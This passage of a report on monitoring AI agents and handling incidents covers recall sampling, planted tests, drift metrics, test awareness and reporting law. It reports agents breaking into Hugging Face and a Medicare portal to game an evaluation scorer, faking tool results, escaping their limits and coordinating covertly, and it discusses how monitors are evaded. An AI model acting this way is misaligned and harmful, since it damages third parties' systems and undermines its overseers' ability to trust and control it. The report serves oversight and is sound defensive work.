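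To lower the limit to ten missed tasks a day, they would have to review about 300,000 tasks without finding a harmful one. They could do that over 100 days, but the result would describe a single monitor only if the agent, its users and the threshold stayed much the same throughout. Because the classifier actually misses five tasks a day, they would also probably find one or two harmful tasks, which would raise the limit.

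Developers face the same difficulty when they measure rare failures before release. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the number of labelled samples needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a failure ten times rarer requires ten times as many samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use language models on such a large scale.

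Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. If they mislabel one in 1,000 harmless tasks as harmful, they will report about three misses in a sample of 3,000 tasks, and the company will conclude that its monitor misses about 1,000 a day. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

Such checks assume that someone can establish the right answer, but operators often lack ground truth. Rao and colleagues quote a NIST workshop participant who said that measuring and recording the uncertainty of monitoring results is extremely important but "ignored". A company could start by publishing the sample size and the upper limit alongside any claim that a review found nothing.

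Staff can use their time better by sampling some groups of tasks more heavily than others, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose 15,000 unflagged tasks scored just below the classifier's threshold. If staff review 1,500 of them and find one harmful task, they can estimate that the group contains about ten. This finds near misses efficiently, but staff are still unlikely to find a harmful task that the classifier scored as completely harmless, because it is among 980,000 others. To find such tasks, staff could group tasks by something other than the classifier's score, for example by reviewing more of the tasks that changed live data.

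Developers who can run altered versions of a model can also use importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to a particular request. Researchers sample from a less safe model and correct for the difference. If the less safe model produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method depends on finding a less safe model that does the same harmful things as the real one, and it doesn't estimate how often users make the request.

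When staff find a missed task, its cause determines what they should change. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system that checks content quality for a company, sorts misses by causes such as a badly calibrated score, a model that didn't recognise what it saw, and an ambiguous policy. If the coding agent's classifier scored a leaked password just below the threshold, lowering the threshold might help. If reviewers disagree about whether a deletion was harmful, the company needs a clearer rule.

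### Planting known cases

Staff can measure recall with far fewer cases if they plant harmful tasks themselves. If the monitor flags 190 of 200 planted tasks, its estimated recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Staff can avoid real damage by giving the monitor records of past incidents, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, or by running the agent on a copy of the database.

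This estimate applies only to the kinds of harm that staff planted. Suppose the real harmful tasks are 60 password leaks and 40 unrequested deletions, and the monitor catches 95% of the leaks but only 30% of the deletions. Its true recall is 69%, but a test that planted only password leaks would give 95%. Planted cases may also be more obvious than real ones.

Random review can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant, but when harm is rare, it needs a very large sample to do so reliably. The company should use both planted tests and random review. When a review or an incident reveals a new kind of harm, staff should plant variations of it in later tests.

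Staff can also plant test cases among the flags that people review. If the monitor flags a planted leak and the reviewer dismisses it, the weakness is in the review, and retraining the monitor will not fix it.

### Baselines and drift

A test result becomes less reliable as the agent's work changes. One common measure of drift is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of different groups at two times:

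PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is group i's share in the baseline period, aᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the company divides tasks into risky ones, which involve live data or passwords, and all others. If risky tasks rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the index is:

(0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) ≈ 0.08

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as too small to matter, so the index would not trigger an alarm. But the agent now carries out 100,000 more risky tasks a day. If all the harm comes from risky tasks and grows in proportion to their number, harmful tasks double from 100 to 200.

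The index is even less sensitive to a change in the harm itself. If harmful tasks rose from 100 to 1,000 out of a million a day and the company could count them perfectly, a PSI calculated from the shares of harmful and harmless tasks would be only about 0.002. The company should therefore set separate alarms for small groups that matter. At that volume, chance alone would rarely move a 10% share by even a tenth of a percentage point, so an alarm for a group that size could be quite sensitive.

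A drift measure also needs a sensible baseline. Participants at the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and Rao and colleagues list baselines as a gap, along with thresholds for how far a system may deviate before someone must act. They add that some changes appear only over long periods, which makes tracking them expensive.

A new agent has no history to use as a baseline. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) instead compares each run with other runs by means of a z-score:

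z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a measurement from one run, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement in the other runs. If a coding task makes 90 network requests while others average 30, with a standard deviation of 10, its z-score is 6, which is worth investigating. This method can miss a fault that affects every run, because the fault also shifts the average.

Interventions complicate the comparison further. One workshop participant asked how linking monitoring and intervention more closely would affect drift detection. If the company starts blocking suspicious uploads, fewer will succeed, and someone who looks only at completed uploads might conclude that the agent has become safer, although it may still be attempting just as many.

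### Tests on real and realistic data

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way for OpenAI to use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They removed identifying information from conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then estimated how often the new model misbehaved. After the release, they applied the same grader to real traffic to check the forecast.

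The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases. For the types of forbidden content where a comparison was possible, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

Its forecasts of the exact rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real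 service, not from changes in what users asked.

The same grader produced both the forecast and the measured outcome, so comparing them can miss the grader's own errors. If the grader can't recognise a certain kind of deception, it will miss it before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate graders, and that this accuracy often depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning. They had validated the graders earlier, but the graders could still make errors on new kinds of misbehaviour.

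In their data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A company that took its baseline from a single week could easily mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model.

Even a large sample of real conversations will miss very rare events. For example, Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest stratified sampling as a partial remedy, but it would not help with a danger that arises only from a tool that earlier users did not have.

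Realistic tests can also show that an expensive monitor is worse than a simple one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim success after failing a task. On a benchmark of agent tasks, a small statistical classifier that flagged 10% of the records found 72% of the false claims. The best language model found only 13%, barely better than the roughly 10% that flagging at random would find. In another comparison, language models tended to accept the claims of agents that sounded confident.

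Half of the statistical classifier's flags were false alarms, a precision of 50%. Precision could be that high because false claims were fairly common, at about 7% of the records. If the software company used the classifier to look for harm that affects one task in 10,000, and the classifier performed equally well, it would flag 100,000 tasks a day, 72 of which would be harmful.

### When a system recognises a test

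Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether records of its own work came from tests or from real users. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge, but OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study by AISI, found that in a majority of its simulated tasks, most models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. A test can overestimate the danger if a model thinks nothing is real and breaks rules it would otherwise follow, or underestimate it if the model realises that the test is about its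 own behaviour and is more careful than usual.

Both errors can also distort a test of the monitor. If the agent behaves well because it recognises the test, the monitor has few harmful acts to detect. If the agent misbehaves openly because it thinks nothing is real, its harmful acts may be easier to detect than they would be in deployment.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. In the OpenAI study, simulations based on real conversations produced signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that change. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the results of an agent's tool calls, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and other information. Another model, asked to tell real records from simulated ones, mistook the simulated record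 for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% when the simulation was made without the extra information.

AISI has also compared test runs with records of its staff using Claude Code. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that these records help researchers tell whether a model recognises a test by its task or by its computing environment. The software company could similarly plant a harmful instruction in an ordinary repair job and change as little else as possible.

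### How monitors fail in service

The table lists five common ways for a monitor to fail, with a sign that staff can look for.

| Failure | What happens | Sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | People stop examining flags carefully | They dismiss flags faster and miss more planted cases | Plant known cases in the review queue |
| Stale threshold | A threshold chosen for earlier tasks no longer suits current ones | The number of flags changes although nobody changed the monitor | Measure both error rates again on recent tasks |
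| Gap in coverage | Some tasks or actions never reach the monitor | The agent's task count exceeds the monitor's, or outsiders report harm that it has no record of | Compare the monitor's records with network and billing records |
| Optimisation against the monitor | Training or repeated attempts favour behaviour that the monitor does not flag | Flags fall, but harm found by other means does not | Keep a separate monitor that plays no part in training |
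| Recognition of tests | The system behaves differently when it thinks it is in a test | Its reasoning mentions tests, or it behaves better in tests than in similar real tasks | Build tests from real tasks |

Alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of high recall. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of flagged harmful tasks when they have few flags to examine, but only 60% when they have thousands. With the software company's classifier alone, they would recognise 57 of the 95 harmful tasks it flagged. Adding the reviewer model would reduce the number of harmful tasks flagged to 86, but reviewers would recognise 77 of them, so the company would stop more. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own with planted cases.

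People who receive too many requests for feedback may also stop responding. Participants at the NIST workshops said that users tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy, so a fall in complaints may only mean that people have stopped answering.

A threshold can stop being suitable even if the classifier works as before. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless tasks of a risky kind and 0.11% of other harmless tasks. At a million tasks a day, it produces about 5,000 false alarms a day if 10% of tasks are risky, and about 8,900 if that share doubles to 20%. Staff might raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, but this would also lower recall at a time when more of the agent's work is risky.

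Gaps in coverage often come from cost and how companies organise their records. Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, especially for long agent tasks. Logs may be spread across many machines, and employees may use AI services through personal accounts that the employer cannot see. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, a company might monitor chat messages thoroughly because it already stores them, but neglect the commands its agents run.

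Optimisation against a monitor is difficult to detect with that monitor alone, because fewer flags could mean either less harm or better evasion. Suppose the monitor flags the coding agent half as often after retraining. If random reviews, customers' reports and a monitor that the developers never used in training also find about half as much harm as before, the agent has probably improved. If only the original monitor's count has fallen, the developers should suspect that training has taught the agent to avoid being flagged.

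## Reporting incidents and dividing responsibility

After an alarm, responders must decide how serious the incident is, save the evidence, tell those affected, find the cause, repair the fault and publish what they learned. IT security teams have long worked this way. An AI incident adds work to every step, mainly because investigators must also explain why a model acted as it did and check whether other copies have done the same.

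| Step | Ordinary IT incident response | What an AI incident adds |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Judge how serious the alarm is and who should handle it | Ask whether the model ignored a limit, even if it did little damage |
| Preserving evidence | Copy logs and disks before repairing anything | Save the model version, instructions, memory, permissions and reasoning |
| Notification | Tell affected customers, suppliers and authorities | Tell the model's developer and anyone whose systems the agent reached |
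| Investigation | Trace how an intruder got in or what failed | Reconstruct why the model acted, including causes in its training |
| Repair | Close the gap, replace passwords, rebuild machines | Retrain or restrict the model and check its other deployments |
| Publication | Describe the fault and the repair | Describe the behaviour so that other developers can look for it |

When an intruder is an AI agent rather than a person, most of the extra work falls to whoever runs the agent. The victim needs much the same response in either case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

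Hugging Face met one new problem when it tried to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own servers instead, and advises others to have one ready before an incident.

### Finding out why a model acted

*SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that responders treat models, prompts, retrieved documents and tool permissions as primary objects of an incident. After the coding agent emptied the customer database, its audit trail would have shown what it had read and done, but investigators would also have needed a copy of the model, the agent's standing instructions and its notes from earlier sessions. If the developer had replaced the model the next morning without keeping a copy, nobody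 could have tested the one that did the damage.

Testing it may take many attempts, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent empties the database in one of every 200 runs from the same starting point. Investigators who repeat the task 200 times have only a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of seeing it happen. They need about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

Keeping a dangerous model as evidence also carries a risk. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company moved the saved versions of the affected models to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

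Agents may also falsify the evidence. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that more than 96 contained tool results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. But a better fake could escape notice, which is another reason to check transcripts against network records.

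*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes into three kinds. System factors include training data, contextual factors include hidden instructions that the agent reads, and cognitive factors include misunderstanding a request. All three could have contributed to the loss of the customer database. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, an administrator had given it access to the live database, and the agent treated that database as disposable. Fixing only the permissions would leave the other two causes in place.

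In the Hugging Face case, the agents' motive could be found in their reasoning but not in the victim's logs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and they most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers they needed but believed the scorer would reject them. They were wrong, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because the company's version of the scorer had no check that would have rejected those answers.

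OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board where they coordinated the attack. The reasons a model gives for its actions can differ from its real ones, but this pattern supports the reasons the agents gave. One possible fix is therefore to give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task, which a search for software vulnerabilities would not have suggested.

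Finally, the developer has to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. Few deployers could afford such a search, so they have good reason to keep records they can search cheaply.

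### Two incidents compared

Through that review, OpenAI also found an earlier intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The two cases differ in who noticed the intrusion first and how long the developer took to tell the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
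| Who noticed first | The victim, by 16 July | The developer, by 12 August |
| OpenAI linked it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by the victim | Late September, by the prime minister |
| Time from first access to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

(The Medicare figure counts from the American date of the access. By Australian dates it is 83 days.)

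OpenAI could have acted before the Hugging Face attack began. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline, saved its storage and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

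Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. The alert on 27 June had worked, and the mistake was in triage. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. An IT team probably saw the event as a compromised server that it had repaired. Someone who also knew about the May observation might have recognised agents that kept finding ways past their limits.

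Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

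OpenAI has since begun writing an escalation procedure for misbehaving models. It will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause the activity, notify outsiders or approve a restart. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also calls for clear authority to take disruptive action. Such a rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June if it had given the on-call staff a reason to stop the run before they fully understood it.

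Outside investigators could not establish why OpenAI staff missed the earlier warnings. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports, and their agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Their findings are good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the explanation for the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

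METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR asks for access to training data and permission to run the models involved. Developers could reasonably object that such access exposes trade secrets and dangerous capabilities, though investigators could work on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI.

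In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the access and then at least 29 days to report it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not reported it.

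OpenAI sent its notice to an address where the public can report security vulnerabilities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident as low-impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

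The low rating made sense for an ordinary vulnerability, since neither OpenAI nor the agency had found evidence that OpenAI's agent had accessed patient records. But the rating did not reflect that an American company's agent had entered a government system on its own initiative. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI's staff had also seen the incident as a technical matter and so had contacted their technical counterparts. A notice of this kind should therefore state plainly that an AI agent was responsible and go to a named official as well as the security team.

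Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it understood an incident. He said it had reported a later intrusion in New South Wales within 48 hours, which he credited to real-time monitoring of training. Faster notices will include more mistakes, and an agency that receives many such notices may start to ignore them. The developer can limit these problems by sending a short first notice that separates what it knows from what it suspects, and then updating it.

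### Who can see what

OpenAI both built and ran the models involved in these incidents, so it held most of the records. When several organisations share those roles, each has less information about an incident.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts the model | Prompts, reasoning, activations, training history and similar behaviour for other customers | The deployer's internal systems and the damage to outsiders |
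| Deployer | The task, the user, the agent's permissions and its tool calls | The model's training and other deployers' incidents |
| Cloud provider | The account holder, computing use and network connections | What the task was for |
| Affected third party | What happened on its own systems | Which model acted, for whom and why |
| Authority | What others report or the law lets it demand | Incidents that nobody reports |

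Suppose the software company licenses the model for its coding agent from a developer, and a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent attack a supplier's server. The company can suspend the agent at once and save its record of the task. The developer can save the model's reasoning and check whether other customers' agents have read the same page. The supplier can assess the damage, but it may not know whom to call. A cloud provider could trace the connection to the company's account and pass on the supplier's message.

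Each duty should go to the party with the means to perform it. The deployer contains the damage and notifies the developer, because it controls the agent's permissions and knows which systems the agent connected to. The developer investigates causes within the model and warns other customers. A contract should settle these duties in advance, including how long each party keeps its records and who responds to incidents at night.

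This chain does not work for open-weight models, because the developer does not run the downloaded copies. It receives no records of what they do and cannot suspend or repair them. The person running a copy may be the attacker, who won't report anything. The victim may not be able to tell whether the attacker is using a hosted model or an open-weight one, as Hugging Face initially could not.

A cloud provider may still be able to help if the attacker rents its computers, but not if the attacker uses their own. A legal deadline that begins when a developer learns of an incident also achieves little if the developer never does. The problem could grow, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones.

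### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to monitor operation, suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and inform the developer and then the authorities of any serious incident. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. They must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

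Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that a voluntary code of practice turns this duty into detailed commitments. In the United States, the main state laws are California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Who must act | Deadline for reporting | Status |
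|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | None, as it requires continuous monitoring | Applies since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest cases | Same as Article 72 |
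| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | In force since August 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

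The EU postponed the high-risk requirements through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The requirements will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from a later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendments didn't change Article 73's starting date, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so few developers are likely to report under Article 73 before December 2027. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

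In September, after Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, the company argued that developers lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that nobody intended (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI has signed the EU code, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both have a point, because the code sets a standard for serious harm but gives less guidance on an agent that ignores its limits and does little damage.

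The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune. Fortune's statement that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents is too broad, because California requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The state's definition mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk. It might cover agents that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but probably not the Medicare access.

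Few other countries have comparable rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it studied outside the EU had a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents. South Korea's general AI law provides no reporting channel, so the only way to report incidents is through an older system for financial companies. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic told its inquiry they would welcome.

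The rules in the table might not have helped Services Australia, even with full compliance. These rules direct reports to developers and authorities, and do not generally require a developer to tell an outside organisation that the developer's own agent broke in. (Data protection law may require this if personal data leak.) The rules also focus on harm, so they would probably not have covered OpenAI's observations in May and June, when a report could have done the most good. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore considers whether reporting duties include near misses when it compares countries' arrangements.

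### Whether incident reporting belongs with control

The 2026 Singapore Consensus places incident response under societal resilience, which makes sense for reports whose readers cannot change the system involved. Governments also need such reports to prepare for emergencies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggesting that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident, and it proposes that companies share accident scenarios for use in government exercises. An open-weight model may have no operator who can act on a report, so preparing potential victims may be the only option.

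On the other hand, a monitor controls nothing until somebody acts on its alarm. On 27 June OpenAI had an alert, a correct link to the evaluation and the power to stop it, but no good rule for deciding when to do so. If triage and escalation are treated as part of another field, a funder could pay for excellent detectors and leave out the step that failed at OpenAI. Notification can also lead to action, since Services Australia took its portal offline only after OpenAI's email.

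It is better to divide the work by what it changes. Research belongs to monitoring and control if it helps someone stop, repair or restrict a particular AI system, or find the same fault in its other deployments. That includes triage rules, preserving a model as evidence, reconstructing why it acted as it did, and exchanging records with a victim to identify the agent responsible. National incident databases, emergency exercises and help for victims belong to societal resilience, because they prepare people for failures without acting on the system that failed.

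A single report can serve both control and resilience. If the software company tells its model's developer about a hidden instruction, and the developer blocks it for every customer, the report has served control. An authority that adds the same report to its annual statistics is using it for resilience. A funder can avoid counting the work twice by asking whether each project would help developers act on such reports faster or improve the statistics that governments compile from them.
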